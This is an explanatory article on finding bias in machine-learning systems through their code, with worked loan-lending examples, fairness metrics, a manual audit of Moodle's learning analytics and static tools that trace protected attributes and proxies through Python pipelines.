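# Code-level methods for detecting bias in machine-learning systems

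## What bias in a machine-learning system is and where code can show it

A machine-learning system derives its decision rule from past cases, using steps that programmers write. Lenders, hospitals and employers use such systems to decide on loans, diagnoses and job applications. A system is biased when it systematically and unfairly disadvantages some people in favour of others, a definition that *Software Fairness* (Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues, 2022) uses in its survey of 164 publications. The disadvantage usually follows a protected attribute, a personal characteristic such as sex, race or age for which law or ethics restricts differences in treatment.

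Code-level bias detection looks for the step in a machine-learning system at which a difference between groups arises or grows. The inspector examines the source code, the pipeline (the sequence of code steps that turns raw data into a trained model and its decisions) and the procedure that trains and evaluates the model. An outcome audit, by contrast, compares the decisions that different groups receive without examining how the system produced them.

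### From raw records to a loan decision

A bank might want a program to approve or refuse applications for personal loans. Data collection usually begins with a database query that pulls, for example, five years of past applications and the repayment history of each loan. The conditions in that query determine who is in the data. If it selects only online applications, it leaves out customers who applied at a branch, who are probably older.

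Next, the bank joins and cleans the data, matching each application to a record from a credit bureau, a company that keeps credit histories. The default join in pandas, a widely used Python library for tables, keeps only rows that have a match in both tables, so it drops applicants without a bureau record and gives no error message. Schelter and Stoyanovich point out in *Taming Technical Bias in Machine Learning Pipelines* that joins and filters can change the proportions of protected groups even when neither uses the protected attribute. They call such defects data distribution bugs.

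To illustrate their account of missing values, suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 50 of the men and 150 of the women leave the field for sex blank. The table shows 450 men and 350 women. A common cleaning step fills every blank with the most frequent value, here "male", which changes the counts to 650 men and 350 women. The pipeline has relabelled 150 women as men, and any later comparison of the sexes that relies on this column will be wrong.

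Feature encoding converts data such as employment type, postcode and free text into numbers that a model can use. Schelter and Stoyanovich describe code that replaces a person's name with a word embedding, which is a ready-made list of numbers representing a word. Rare non-Western names may have no embedding, and if a later line of code drops the rows without one, it removes people of particular ethnic groups.

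A line of code also sets the target, the quantity the model predicts. Creditworthiness itself isn't recorded in any database, so the bank has to use something it has recorded, perhaps whether a borrower went the first two years without a payment more than 90 days late. It has this record only for people it lent to.

Sound practice is to split the data into three separate parts: one to train the model, one to choose between versions of it (the validation set) and one for the final check (the test set). Schelter and Stoyanovich report that even experts break such rules in highly cited studies, for instance by tuning settings on the test set or leaving out troublesome subsets of the data. Leaving out data matters most for fairness, because the records of minority groups are more prone to quality problems and so more likely to be left out.

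The trained model gives each applicant a score, such as an estimated repayment probability of 0.83. A threshold turns the score into a decision, often in a single comparison like `score >= 0.75`. Changing the threshold changes every group's approval rate, but rarely by the same amount.

Evaluation code then measures the system's performance on the test set, where a good overall figure can hide poor results for one group. In Schelter and Stoyanovich's running example, a fictional data scientist builds a classifier to find patients at risk of serious complications. It passes her company's standard checks on accuracy and variance. When she looks more closely, she finds that accuracy is lower for middle-aged women, and any of the earlier steps could be the cause. Problems can also arise after release, since new records pass through the same code. If one data supplier changes its format, predictions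 may get worse only for the people in that supplier's records.

### Pre-existing, technical and emergent bias

In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted bias in computer systems into three kinds, which Schelter and Stoyanovich apply to machine learning. Pre-existing bias originates in society and typically enters the system through its input data. If the bank's loan officers spent years refusing women they would have accepted had they been men, the records contain those refusals, and a model trained to imitate the officers will continue the pattern. Technical bias arises from the system's operation, as with the join that loses customers or the cleaning step that records women as men. Emergent bias arises once the system is in use. Schelter and Stoyanovich give the example of web search, where people trust the top results and so come to see them as what a good answer looks like.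 In lending, it might arise when applicants the system refuses never build up a repayment record with the bank and so look just as risky the next time they apply.

Technical bias is the kind of bias that can be found in code. A programmer can identify the line responsible, count the members of each group before and after it runs, then change the line and count again. Schelter and Stoyanovich argue that this makes technical bias a suitable target for technical repair, because the builders of a system should be able to measure any bias it introduces and find the cause. They argue that nobody can scientifically verify whether pre-existing bias is present, because the answer depends on what one believes about the world behind the data.

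These kinds of bias overlap in practice. When a programmer chooses to set the target to "a loan officer approved this application", pre-existing bias enters the model through that line of code. An inspector can find the line and say what it does, but the code cannot show whether the bank's officers had been unfair. Technical bias can also amplify a disadvantage that was already in the data. For emergent bias, the code shows at most the preconditions, such as a monthly retraining job whose only new data are the loans that the system itself approved.

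### Measuring a difference between groups

An inspector needs a measure of bias to say that a step in the code made it worse. Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, name demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds as the most widely recognised definitions of fairness. All three compare probabilities between groups. For a loan decision, A is the protected attribute, D is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and Y is 1 for an applicant who would repay and 0 for one who would default.

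The selection rate of a group is the share of its applicants whom the system approves:

SR(a) = P(D = 1 | A = a)

The impact ratio divides that rate by the rate of the most favoured group:

IR(a) = SR(a) / (highest SR of any group)

Demographic parity requires SR(a) = SR(b) for every pair of groups, so every impact ratio is 1. Soremekun and colleagues call this condition "group fairness", but the term can also mean equality between groups on any such statistic, including error rates.

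Equal opportunity looks only at people who would repay, and requires that they have the same chance of approval in each group:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

The same condition in terms of errors is an equal false negative rate, the share of good applicants whom the system refuses. Equalized odds adds a requirement about people who would default, whose chance of approval (the false positive rate) must also be equal:

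P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and for y = 1

Individual discrimination concerns pairs of people. It occurs when the system f decides differently for two applicants who differ only in the protected attribute and in what necessarily changes with it, such as the title "Mr" or "Ms":

f(x, a) ≠ f(x′, b)

Soremekun and colleagues give a more general condition for individual fairness, |f(a) − f(a′)| ≤ τ, where a and a′ are two similar individuals and τ is a tolerance the analyst chooses. The result then depends heavily on which individuals count as similar. A system can pass a test that compares pairs of individuals and fail one that compares groups, or the reverse. For example, if one branch office's rule rejects women and another's rejects men, the overall rejection rates for women and men may be equal even though many individuals suffer discrimination.

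Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply, and the bank approves 60 from group A and 42 from group B. The impact ratio for group B is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. The usual threshold is 0.80, known as the four-fifths rule, which comes from 1978 US guidelines on employee selection. Under those guidelines, federal enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024).

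Under the guidelines, this is a rule of thumb. A smaller gap may still count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers. In the loan example, the gap of 18 percentage points is about 2.5 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap that large roughly once in a hundred times. Approvals of 6 out of 10 and 4 out of 10 give an even lower ratio, 0.67, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

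The threshold's legal standing is changing. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC plans to rescind its part of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. Lending has separate rules. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) explains that the main federal regulation on equal credit lost its "effects test", which covered policies that unintentionally disadvantage a group, in July 2026. For the loan system, 0.80 is therefore only a measurement convention.

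A ratio of 0.70 looks like a clear result until the repayment column comes in. Suppose the bank somehow knew what every applicant would do, including those it refused:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 54 | 36 |
| Approved, would default | 6 | 6 |
| Refused, would repay | 6 | 4 |
| Refused, would default | 34 | 54 |
| Selection rate | 60% | 42% |
| False negative rate | 6 of 60 = 10% | 4 of 40 = 10% |
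| False positive rate | 6 of 40 = 15% | 6 of 60 = 10% |

Both groups have the same false negative rate, so the system satisfies equal opportunity, but it fails the four-fifths rule. It also fails equalized odds, because would-be defaulters in group A get a loan more often than those in group B. To reach a ratio of 0.80, the bank would have to approve 48 people from group B, six more than now. If all six would default, group B's false positive rate doubles to 20%. If the six include the four good applicants the bank had refused, group B's false negative rate drops to zero while group A's stays at 10%, so the system no longer satisfies equal opportunity.

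This conflict is general. When the share of people who would repay (the base rate) differs between groups, no system can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds unless its approvals are unrelated to repayment. It also cannot satisfy equalized odds while keeping repayment rates among approved applicants equal across groups, except in extreme cases such as a system that never approves a defaulter.

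An inspector therefore has to choose a measure before reading the code, and the choice depends on which error does the harm. In the fictional medical classifier example, the data scientist's company interprets her legal duty as requiring equal false negative rates for every combination of gender and age group, where a false negative is a missed patient. For loans, bank regulators, applicants and shareholders may well disagree about which measure to use.

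### Ways of examining a system, and the access they need

None of these measures identifies a cause. The same 0.70 could come from a join that dropped young customers, a badly chosen target or an actual difference in repayment, and telling these apart requires examining how the system works. In static analysis, a person or tool reads the code without running it, for example to trace every place where the postcode ends up. This needs no customer data and can cover branches of the program that rarely run, but it cannot show how many people a filter removes. Dynamic analysis runs the code and records what happens, such as the number of women in the table before and after each step. Its findings may not hold for other data.

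Inspections also differ in what the inspector may see. White-box access covers the code or the model's internals, while black-box access only lets the inspector send inputs and observe outputs. Researchers call the many arrangements in between grey-box. Static analysis requires the code. An outsider can still run the system by submitting test applications, but sees only the final decision, not the intermediate tables.

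Research has tended to study bias that is visible from outside a system. Soremekun and colleagues found that hardly any of the publications they reviewed used white-box methods that work inside the training process. Nepomuceno and Petrillo later reviewed 95 studies and found more work on group fairness and on post-processing, which adjusts a model's outputs after training, than on early stages or the root causes of bias. Methods for finding the line of code responsible for a bias are therefore less mature than methods for measuring the gap in outcomes between groups.

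### The code audit among five audit designs

Code audits have a precedent in the regulation of airline bookings. American Airlines ran SABRE, a reservation system that listed the flights of many carriers, and chose display criteria that put its own flights at the top. The airline's president told the US Congress that it had built the system to get this preferential display. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board responded with a rule requiring such systems to disclose their ranking criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) starts from this case and sets out five designs for investigating an internet platform.

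In a code audit, the researcher obtains the algorithm itself. A noninvasive user audit asks users about their normal dealings with the platform, or collects their results with consent. Without random assignment, it can rarely establish a cause, and people's reports of their own behaviour are unreliable. In a scraping audit, a script sends repeated queries and stores the answers. A sock puppet audit uses programs that pose as users. For a loan system, they would submit fictitious applications that differ only in, say, the applicant's name. A crowdsourced audit replaces the programs with paid or volunteer human testers. The authors considered this design the most promising, partly because they expected it to cause less legal trouble than automated access. The Ada Lovelace Institute later offered regulators a similar list of six methods, with queries through a platform's programming interface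 as a separate method.

Sandvig and colleagues were sceptical of code audits used alone. Companies guard their algorithms as trade secrets, and publishing them would help spammers and other abusers. Reddit, whose code was otherwise open, kept its defence against vote manipulation secret for that reason. Sandvig and colleagues grant that giving the code to trusted experts in confidence would address this concern. Their deeper objection is that reading the code is not enough. Nobody should expect to find a line that tests for race and then discriminates. The result of a formula with many variables is practically impossible to predict without putting in values, and the harm may arise only when an algorithm is combined with a particular dataset.

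Their evidence is a public dispute in which expert programmers read the relevant part of Reddit's ranking code and disagreed about what it did. This is one anecdote about one function, but their argument is sound, and it applies more strongly to a trained model, whose behaviour comes largely from data. It is an objection to reading code in isolation, and a much weaker one to an inspector inside the bank who has both the code and the records and can run the code on them. Sandvig and colleagues note that the people investigating Reddit's algorithm did much the same, feeding data into the code and looking at the output.

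## Setting the scope and reading the source code by hand

An inspector who obtains a system's source code rarely has time to read all of it. The code that prepares data and trains the model may be a small part of a large program, so the inspector has to find it before judging it. *Introducing a Framework for Code based Fairness Audits of Learning Analytics Systems* (Tagharobi and Simbeck, 2022) sets out a manual procedure for this and applies it to Moodle, an open-source platform that schools and universities use to run online courses. Moodle had more than 290 million users at the time. Its optional learning analytics component predicts, for instance, which students are likely to drop out of a course, so that teachers can step in early.

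As outsiders, the two researchers had the public code and documentation but no student records. Their work is therefore close to a pure code audit, which Sandvig and colleagues had doubted would be enough.

### From a whole program to a short list of functions

The procedure has five steps, adapted from a standard for software reviews and a framework for audits inside companies. Auditors first set the scope by deciding what they want to find out, how they will check it and what they will leave out. They must be able to check every criterion with the available material. Without student records, for example, they cannot compare error rates for women and men. In auditing Moodle, Tagharobi and Simbeck left out the effects of each institution's data, how teachers use the predictions, the distortion from recording only online activity, and whether the learning algorithms suited the task.

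The auditors then collect the artifacts, meaning anything that records how the system works, such as source code, developers' comments, manuals and data. They also confine the code to the parts that process data or make predictions. In the bank's loan program, that might exclude the code that prints letters, but not the code that decides who may start an application.

Next the auditors map the remaining code. For each function (a named block of code that does one job) and each class (a group of related functions and the data they share), they note its location and purpose, its inputs and outputs, and the other functions it calls. They also flag each function as relevant, probably relevant or not relevant to each criterion. They use these flags to decide where to look in the fourth step, the assessment. In the last step they interpret the results and give a verdict on each criterion.

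### Three criteria and two ways of reading

Tagharobi and Simbeck propose three criteria. For direct discrimination, the auditor checks whether the system processes a protected attribute at any point in making a prediction. For fair data processing, the auditor checks whether steps such as training and evaluation select and divide the data properly. For proper assumptions and parameters, the auditor examines the fixed values and choices programmers have written into the code and how they affect the results. The last two criteria overlap, since a limit on the size of the training data is both a fixed value and a way of selecting data.

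Checking for direct discrimination requires a line-by-line reading, which Tagharobi and Simbeck call a systematic review. The auditor checks whether each line uses sex, ethnicity or another protected attribute. A system fails the criterion if even one line in the predictive process does, so the auditor has to read all the relevant code before concluding that there are no such lines.

That method would miss many problems with data processing and assumptions, because lines that are harmless individually can do damage together. In the loan program, one function might replace a blank income with 0. Another, by a different programmer, might delete applicants with an income of 0 as errors. If they run in that order, the program deletes everyone who left the field blank. To catch this, the auditor has to follow the functions in the order the program calls them. Tagharobi and Simbeck call this a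 process review. It usually involves a debugger, a tool that pauses a program at a chosen line so that a person can see the current values of its variables.

### The audit of Moodle

Tagharobi and Simbeck examined Moodle 3.10.4 as of May 2021. The whole program had 2.6 million lines of code in about 12,000 classes. They audited only the learning analytics component, which had about 35,000 lines in four packages, a little over 1% of the total. The component was mostly written in PHP and contained 237 classes and about 1,300 functions. They read it by hand because common static analysis tools mainly look for programming errors and security holes.

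They flagged the functions as follows:

| Criterion | Relevant if the function... | Probably relevant if it... | Relevant | Probably relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct discrimination | processes user data | processes sample data, but not user data directly | 30 | 83 |
| Fair data processing | is part of the predictive process, such as training or evaluation | connects to that process, for example by calculating a feature | 162 | 237 |
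| Proper assumptions and parameters | makes an assumption about the predictive process | contains an assumption connected to that process | 136 | 167 |

To check for direct discrimination, Tagharobi and Simbeck examined all 113 functions in the first row. Only two used private details, such as a user's name or picture, which could reveal sex, age or ethnicity. Neither function takes part in prediction, so they concluded that Moodle's predictions do not use protected attributes. Even this line-by-line review depended on knowing which functions call which, because an auditor who looked only at the lines using private details would have raised a false alarm.

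This conclusion is well supported for those 35,000 lines, but Tagharobi and Simbeck acknowledge that they could not completely rule out an influence from elsewhere in Moodle. Even without protected attributes, other inputs might act as proxies for them. The ready-made dropout model uses 49 features, according to the workshop handout *Moodle Learning Analytics* (Fernsel, 2023). Most of Moodle's indicators measure participation, such as whether a student only reads a forum or also replies. A student with a poor internet connection, or one who hesitates to write in a second language, might score low on these without being any more likely to drop out.

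For the other two criteria, Tagharobi and Simbeck sorted the relevant functions by the process they support: creating a model (21 functions), training it (61), evaluating it (44), making predictions (43) or deleting it (2). Some functions, such as those that calculate features, belong to several processes. The researchers stepped through each process in a test environment, without analysing any sample data. They found three problems in training and evaluation, and none in the other three processes.

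### How the three problems could harm a group

The program trains on only the first 500 MB of a dataset and does not check whether what it keeps is still diverse. Suppose a university has 800 MB of records sorted by type of course, and the last 300 MB come from evening classes, where students are older and more of them have jobs. The model would learn nothing from these students' records. It might treat logging in only at weekends as a sign that they are about to drop out, or fail to detect the signs that matter for them.

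If the records are in random order, however, the cut leaves each group's proportion about the same, and a small college may never reach the limit. Tagharobi and Simbeck had no data to show how often the cut does damage. Large sites also strain the software in a way unrelated to the 500 MB limit. Moodle's *Review the memory usage of the evaluation process*, an entry in the project's issue tracker, describes an evaluation on Moodle's own course site that ran out of memory and crashed when it had around 6,000 participants to load for a course.

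Fernsel warns that Moodle also stops collecting and processing data after 20 minutes by default, which can lead to incomplete and faulty models. How much data is lost depends on the server, so two universities with identical code and similar students could get different models.

The second problem is that, before evaluation, the program checks only that the data contain at least two examples of each target class. For the dropout model, that means two students who dropped out and two who did not, so an archive of 1,000 students with two dropouts would pass. If both dropouts were men, the model would have no example of a woman dropping out and might overlook women in difficulty, who would then get no offer of help. The low minimum makes no difference on a site with hundreds of dropouts of each sex. Raising it would not fully solve the problem, because the program counts examples per class regardless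 of sex, and 200 dropouts could also all be men.

Third, Moodle gives users only an F1 score as a measure of the model's quality. This number combines precision, the share of flagged students who really do drop out, with recall, the share of dropouts whom the model flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 students will drop out, 80 from a majority group and 20 from a minority. The model flags 72 of the 80 and 8 of the 20. It also wrongly flags 16 majority students and 4 minority students. Precision and recall are both 80%, so the overall F1 score is 0.80, but the score is 0.86 for the majority and 0.50 for the minority. A teacher who sees only the overall score cannot tell that the model misses 12 of the 20 minority students who need help.

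The score can keep people from noticing that the model treats students differently, even though the score itself does not. Tagharobi and Simbeck recommend showing several metrics with explanations. This would help, but precision and recall calculated across all students would hide the gap in this example just as well. Users would need the figures for each group.

### Later attempts to test Moodle with data

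Simbeck's group at HTW Berlin then looked for evidence from data. Fernsel, Kalff and Simbeck explain in *Where Is the Evidence?* (2024) that they knew of no suitable public test data and that Moodle had no way to import any. Realistic data are also hard to invent because the model needs long, coherent records of behaviour.

Moodle's evaluation mode was little help. It trains a new model on part of a site's data, tests it on the rest, repeats this ten times, and reports the average F1 score and its standard deviation. It then discards the models and their individual predictions. An auditor can therefore use it to evaluate a configuration (the choice of target, features and algorithm), but not the trained model that makes predictions about students. Moodle also labelled the F1 score "accuracy", which is a different measure.

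The researchers wrote a plug-in called LALA ("Let's audit Learning Analytics") to fill these gaps. It stores each trained model with its training data, test data and raw predictions, and lets auditors upload their own test data. With the predictions and each student's gender, an auditor could calculate false negative rates for women and men. The 2024 paper describes the tool but doesn't report any such rates.

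A year later the same three researchers, Fernsel, Kalff and Simbeck, assessed in *Audits for Trust* how far an outsider could audit the dropout model in Moodle 4.3. They collected seven claims about the model from Moodle's documentation and related publications, and judged that an auditor could effectively check only three. One of the other four was that the model works equally well for all learners, whatever their location or financial situation. Testing that claim would require access to a running Moodle site and demographic data about its students. They also found no sign that the developers had considered the risk of bias in the model. They think this risk is worth investigating because earlier studies have repeatedly found that dropout models work better for majority groups.

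The later papers agree with the code audit where they overlap. *Audits for Trust* describes Moodle's score more precisely as a weighted F1, which usually means the average of the two classes' F1 scores, weighted by class size. This average can be very misleading. If 100 of 1,000 students drop out, a model that never flags anyone still scores about 0.85. The paper also repeats the finding of the 500 MB limit and adds that Moodle's documentation does not mention it. Neither paper compares Moodle's errors between groups, so it remains unknown whether the problems in the code have harmed anyone. An earlier study from the group, *Fairness in Learning Analytics* (Riazy, Simbeck and Schreck), analysed the fairness of course-outcome predictions, but it used a dataset from a virtual learning environment and did not test Moodle's code.

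### How a manual reading goes wrong

A program can contain code that never runs. Moodle 3.10.4 contained several machine-learning algorithms, but its analytics used only two, logistic regression and a neural network. Tagharobi and Simbeck mapped the unused functions and left them out of the assessment. An inspector who doesn't separate used from unused code may report a defect that cannot affect anyone. An inspector may also wrongly exclude a function that looks unused in the standard code but runs once a site installs an extension that calls it.

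Poor documentation makes the reading slower and more subjective. Moodle's code had too few comments to explain what its functions were for, so the researchers had to work out the purpose of all 1,300 themselves. Nobody looks again at a function flagged as "not relevant", so a wrong flag goes uncorrected. Tagharobi and Simbeck report no check of whether a second reader would have given the same flags. Given the dispute over Reddit's ranking code, such a check seems worthwhile. Two people could flag the same sample of functions independently and compare results before dividing up the rest.

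Limiting the audit to certain packages carries a similar risk. If a function outside those packages filters the student records before they reach the analytics component, the auditor will miss it. Automated attribute tracking can help because it can follow data across the whole program.

### What to ask for

Public code was all that Tagharobi and Simbeck had. An inspector with the organisation's cooperation should ask for more. *Audits for Trust* sorts the evidence into documentation, raw sources and logs, each of which can concern the system, the model or the data. In practice, the request should include at least these items:

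| Item | What the inspector can do with it |
|---|---|
| Exact code version, with its change history | Read the code that was in use when the system made the decisions in question |
| Deployment build: the code as installed, with plug-ins, local changes and library versions | Find differences between the official code and what actually runs |
| Configuration | See which target, features, algorithm, time limits and thresholds the organisation chose |
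| Data schema: a description of every table and column | Find out where protected attributes are stored, including under unclear names |
| Training and evaluation logs | Check how many records went into the model and whether a limit cut any off |
| Trained model, its training and test data, and its raw predictions | Calculate error rates for each group |

Audit findings can go out of date when the software changes. In the version that Tagharobi and Simbeck audited, models were trained by default with a PHP component that used logistic regression. Moodle removed that component from the standard package in 2025, for Moodle 5.0, because a library it depended on had been abandoned (Moodle, *Remove mlbackend_php plugin from core*). The developer who proposed the change doubted that many sites used the component, but had no statistics. According to Moodle's *Re-enable Analytics on install*, the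 default is now a Python component, and new installations start with analytics switched off. Anyone inspecting a current Moodle site would need to check whether the 500 MB limit and the two-example minimum still apply.

The official code may also differ from what runs on a particular server, so an inspector who downloads the public version would miss any local changes. Tagharobi and Simbeck limit their verdict to unmodified Moodle because any site can add a plug-in with new features, which could include a student's sex. A site can also replace existing code. Moodle's sample configuration file, *config-dist.php*, includes a setting that makes the site run custom scripts in place of some of the standard ones.

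Logs and trained models matter because Moodle comes with untrained models. Each institution trains its own, so the same code can produce a fair model at one university and an unfair one at another. Some logs may already exist. According to Moodle's developer page *Machine learning backends*, the Python component stores performance information, and administrators can open evaluation information through each model's "Log" menu. Logs do not replace the code, however. Fernsel and colleagues found that in Moodle 4.3, fixed settings such as the learning rate and the number of training rounds appeared in neither the documentation nor the logs, so an auditor had to look them up in the source code.

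## Finding protected attributes and proxies in the code

Tagharobi and Simbeck had to examine 113 functions by hand to establish that Moodle's predictions use no protected attributes. Software can do much of this work. The techniques range from a text search that takes seconds to analyses that can prove an attribute has no effect on a decision.

### From name search to data flow

The simplest technique is to search for names that suggest a protected attribute. *FairLint-DL* (2026) describes a code-editor extension that flags columns of a data file as likely to be protected by comparing their names with a few patterns for sex, race, age, nationality, religion and disability. The developer can correct the result. This works for a column called `Gender` but not for one called `c07`. Searching a script for such names also produces false alarms, because a later line may drop the column. *From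 If-Statements to ML Pipelines* (Bui, Heilmann and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason for having a language model identify the features instead.

A parser turns the script into a syntax tree, a diagram of its grammatical structure. In the tree, `data.drop(columns=["sex"])` is a call to the function `drop`, so a tool can tell it apart from a line that selects the column. Python's syntax tree marks where a line stores or loads a variable but does not link the variable's definition to its later uses, as Grafberger, Stoyanovich and Schelter explain in *Lightweight Inspection of Data Preprocessing in Native Machine Learning Pipelines*. Their tool, mlinspect, adds those links.

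The links show that table `X` comes from table `data`, but not which columns were carried over. To trace columns, a tool needs a description of what each library function does, for example that `merge` joins two tables and `rename` changes a column's name. It can then draw a data-flow graph, a diagram whose arrows show which data passes from one operation to the next. Namaki, Floratou and colleagues (2020) built *Vamsa* to find automatically which columns of a dataset contribute to a model's features or target. It does this without running the script, but *CompProv Produces Machine Readable Graphs Encoding Microscopic Algebraic Provenance for Reproducible Computation* (2026) notes that it does not record what happens to the values inside a column.

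The bank's loan program might contain this code, written with pandas and the machine-learning library scikit-learn:

```python
apps = pd.read_csv("applications.csv")
people = pd.read_csv("customers.csv")
data = apps.merge(people, on="customer_id")
data = data.rename(columns={"c07": "segment"})
X = data[["income", "debt", "segment"]]
encode = ColumnTransformer(
    [("cat", OneHotEncoder(), ["segment"])],
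    remainder="passthrough")
model = make_pipeline(encode, LogisticRegression())
model.fit(X, data["repaid"])
```

A search for "sex" or "gender" finds nothing here. But the bank's data schema shows that `c07` in the customer table holds the customer's sex, as F or M. An inspector can mark that column as protected and have a tool follow it:

| Operation | Where the customer's sex is afterwards |
|---|---|
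| `read_csv("customers.csv")` | Column `c07` of `people` |
| `merge` | Column `c07` of `data` |
| `rename` | Column `segment` of `data` |
| `data[[...]]` | Column `segment` of `X` |
| `OneHotEncoder` | Two columns of zeros and ones, one for F and one for M |
| `fit` | Two of the four columns in the feature matrix, the table of numbers from which the model learns |

The tool cannot work out for itself that `c07` means sex, so the result is only as good as the schema.

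It also has to track which columns are used to compute the target. In the medical pipeline that Grafberger and colleagues use as an example, the code labels patients as high-risk if they had more than 1.2 times the average number of complications for their age group. It then drops the age column, so age is not a feature, but the labels the model learns to predict still depend on it.

### Non-interference

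A column can reach the feature matrix without affecting any decision, for instance if the trained model gives it a weight of zero. The property an inspector wants to check is non-interference, a term from computer security, where it means that a secret input cannot influence what an outsider sees. Teuber and Beckert (2023), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, treat the protected attribute as the secret. For a decision program P, a protected attribute g and all other inputs u, non-interference requires

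P(g₁, u) = P(g₂, u) for all g₁, g₂ and u

A program may read a protected attribute even if changing only that attribute never changes the output. For example, the German government publishes a Java program of about 1,500 lines that calculates the wage tax employers must deduct. It asks for the employee's religion because it also calculates church tax, so a search for the names of protected attributes would flag it. Teuber and Beckert checked whether religion could also affect the wage tax, perhaps through a programming error. The program has 35 inputs, too many to test every combination, so they ran an automatic information-flow tool on the versions for 2015 to 2023 and showed that religion had no influence on the wage tax.

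To show this, a tool has to track two kinds of flow. In an explicit flow, the program copies the protected value or calculates with it. In an implicit flow, the value only determines which line runs, as in `if c07 == "F": limit = 5000`. Here the credit limit depends on sex, even though the program never copies the value of `c07` into `limit`.

Urban and Müller, in *An Abstract Interpretation Framework for Input Data Usage*, look at the closely related question of which inputs a program uses. They call an input unused if every result the program can produce remains possible whatever the value of that input. Their method, abstract interpretation, replaces actual values with a simplified description that covers every possible run. In this case the description records, for each variable, whether the result may depend on it. One of their examples is a faulty program for deciding whether a student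 has passed:

```python
passing = True
if not english: english = False
if not math: passing = bonus
if not math: passing = bonus
```

The second line should have changed `passing`, and the last should have checked `science`. The analysis starts from the output, `passing`, and works backwards. The last two lines set `passing` to `bonus` when `math` is false, so the analysis marks `bonus` and `math` as used. It leaves `science` unmarked, along with `english`, because the second line changes only `english` and no later line uses it. A cruder analysis that counts every variable in a condition would wrongly report `english` as used. Urban and Müller suggest that the same method could prove that a hiring program does not use gender in its decisions.

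An "unused" verdict is reliable as long as the program finishes running, but "used" means only "possibly used". If one branch sets the approval threshold to 0.75 for women and another sets it to 0.75 for men, the analysis reports sex as used, although it makes no difference. Mazzucato, Campion and Urban (2024) extended this work to cover how much an input affects the result, not just whether it does.

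### Why Python code causes misses and false alarms

Such guarantees apply only to the parts of a language that a tool can handle. Urban and Müller's prototype accepted a limited subset of Python, without user-defined classes. Python programs can also choose columns while running. For example, `data[settings["extra"]]` selects a column whose name is in a settings file, and `data.select_dtypes("number")` selects every numeric column, including sex if the bank stores it as 0 or 1. A tool that only reads the script cannot determine which columns these lines select. If it ignores these lines, it may miss a use of sex, and if it assumes they could select any column, it will raise false alarms. A tool that treats a whole table as one object will also raise false alarms, because it will flag every model trained on a table that ever contained sex.

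Function calls are also hard to resolve. Python variables have no fixed type, so the same call may run different functions depending on what the variable holds. *PyFlow* (Yao, Gu and Yan, 2026) therefore includes every plausible function, which adds flows that never occur. The tool looks for paths from an untrusted input to a dangerous operation, much as an inspector looks for a path from the sex column to `fit`. In a test on 108 known security flaws in 62 open-source projects, it found 48% of the flaws, more than any of the eight other tools compared, and 71% of its reports were correct. On short programs written for testing, it found 86%. It missed the rest because some attribute names are built as the program runs and because it could not fully analyze some library code.

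These figures are for security flaws, so they give only a rough idea of how well tools would track protected attributes. Tracking may be easier in data-science scripts. Grafberger and colleagues cite an analysis of several million notebooks in which more than 80% of the code cells had little or no branching or looping.

Where static tools fail, an inspector can run the code. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) acknowledges that a tool could record the same information more accurately at run time than its static analysis can estimate it, but recording requires changes to the libraries. A compromise is to give the static tool a summary of the data, as *Are We Lost in the Woods?* (2026) does to find silent errors in machine-learning code.

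### Predicting, measuring and correcting

A tool may find a real use of a protected attribute that is there to protect people. The mlinspect check for bias in the medical pipeline names `race` and `age_group` because it must count each group's members. A naive scan flags that line just as it flags a line that feeds race to the model. Bui and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act encourages organisations to collect sensitive data for auditing and removing bias, so inspectors can expect to find such code.

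Where the code sends the data usually shows what the data is for. If sex goes only to a function that calculates error rates by group, it is used for measurement, and removing it would make the system harder to audit without changing any decisions. If sex determines how much weight each past case gets in training, it changes the model, but the finished model need not take an applicant's sex as an input. If the program applies different approval thresholds to women and men, each decision depends on sex and non-interference fails, even if the programmer meant to correct a bias. That last use carries a legal risk. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) point out in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* that US law may treat simply enforcing equal outcomes as intentional discrimination.

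### Why removing the attribute is not enough

Fairness through unawareness is the rule that a model is fair if no protected attribute is among its inputs. Such a model automatically satisfies non-interference. Teuber and Beckert show that it also satisfies demographic parity if its inputs are statistically independent of the protected attribute, but such independence is rare in lending.

Suppose 1,000 people applied to the bank in the past, 500 from each of two ethnic groups. The loan officers approved 80% of group A and 40% of group B, regardless of where the applicants lived:

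| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Group A applicants | 400 | 100 |
| Group A approved | 320 | 80 |
| Group B applicants | 100 | 400 |
| Group B approved | 40 | 160 |
| Approved overall | 360 of 500 = 72% | 240 of 500 = 48% |

The bank now trains a model to predict the officers' decisions. It deletes the ethnicity column but keeps the area, and approves anyone whose estimated chance of approval is at least 50%. The model approves everyone in the north and nobody in the south. Group A's approval rate stays at 80%, but group B's falls from 40% to 20%, so the impact ratio drops from 0.50 to 0.25. Keeping ethnicity would have been worse, because the model would have approved all of group A and none of group B. Deleting the column helped, but the model still picked up much of the officers' bias from the area.

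Yeom and colleagues found a similar effect in real data on 1,994 US communities. They removed the variables that directly measured race and trained a linear model on the remaining 90 to predict violent crime rates. The model's predictions correlated more strongly with the communities' racial make-up than the recorded crime rates did, with squared correlations of 0.65 and 0.48 respectively.

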